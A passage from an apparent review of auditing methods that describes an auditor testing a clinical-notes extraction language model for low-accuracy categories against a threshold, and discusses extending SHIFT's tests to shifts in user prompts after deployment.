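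They then audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The audit used 2,268 comparisons from 81 notes and a threshold of 83%. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor had no information about the categories, yet it learned to sample the less accurate ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

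Unlike SHIFT, this method can also end with a "pass", which means that the auditor's strategy did not keep finding groups below the threshold. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that did have a failing group, so how convincing a pass is depends on how well the auditor searched.

The method compares one system with a fixed threshold, so it does not show which users have lost accuracy after a change. This question already arises for deployed language models, whose users and tasks change over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum measure how people's prompts change after deployment and how this affects performance. An analyst could represent such prompts as numbers and apply SHIFT's first-stage tests, as Singh and colleagues did with online comments. This would require correct answers for both the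 earlier and later prompts.
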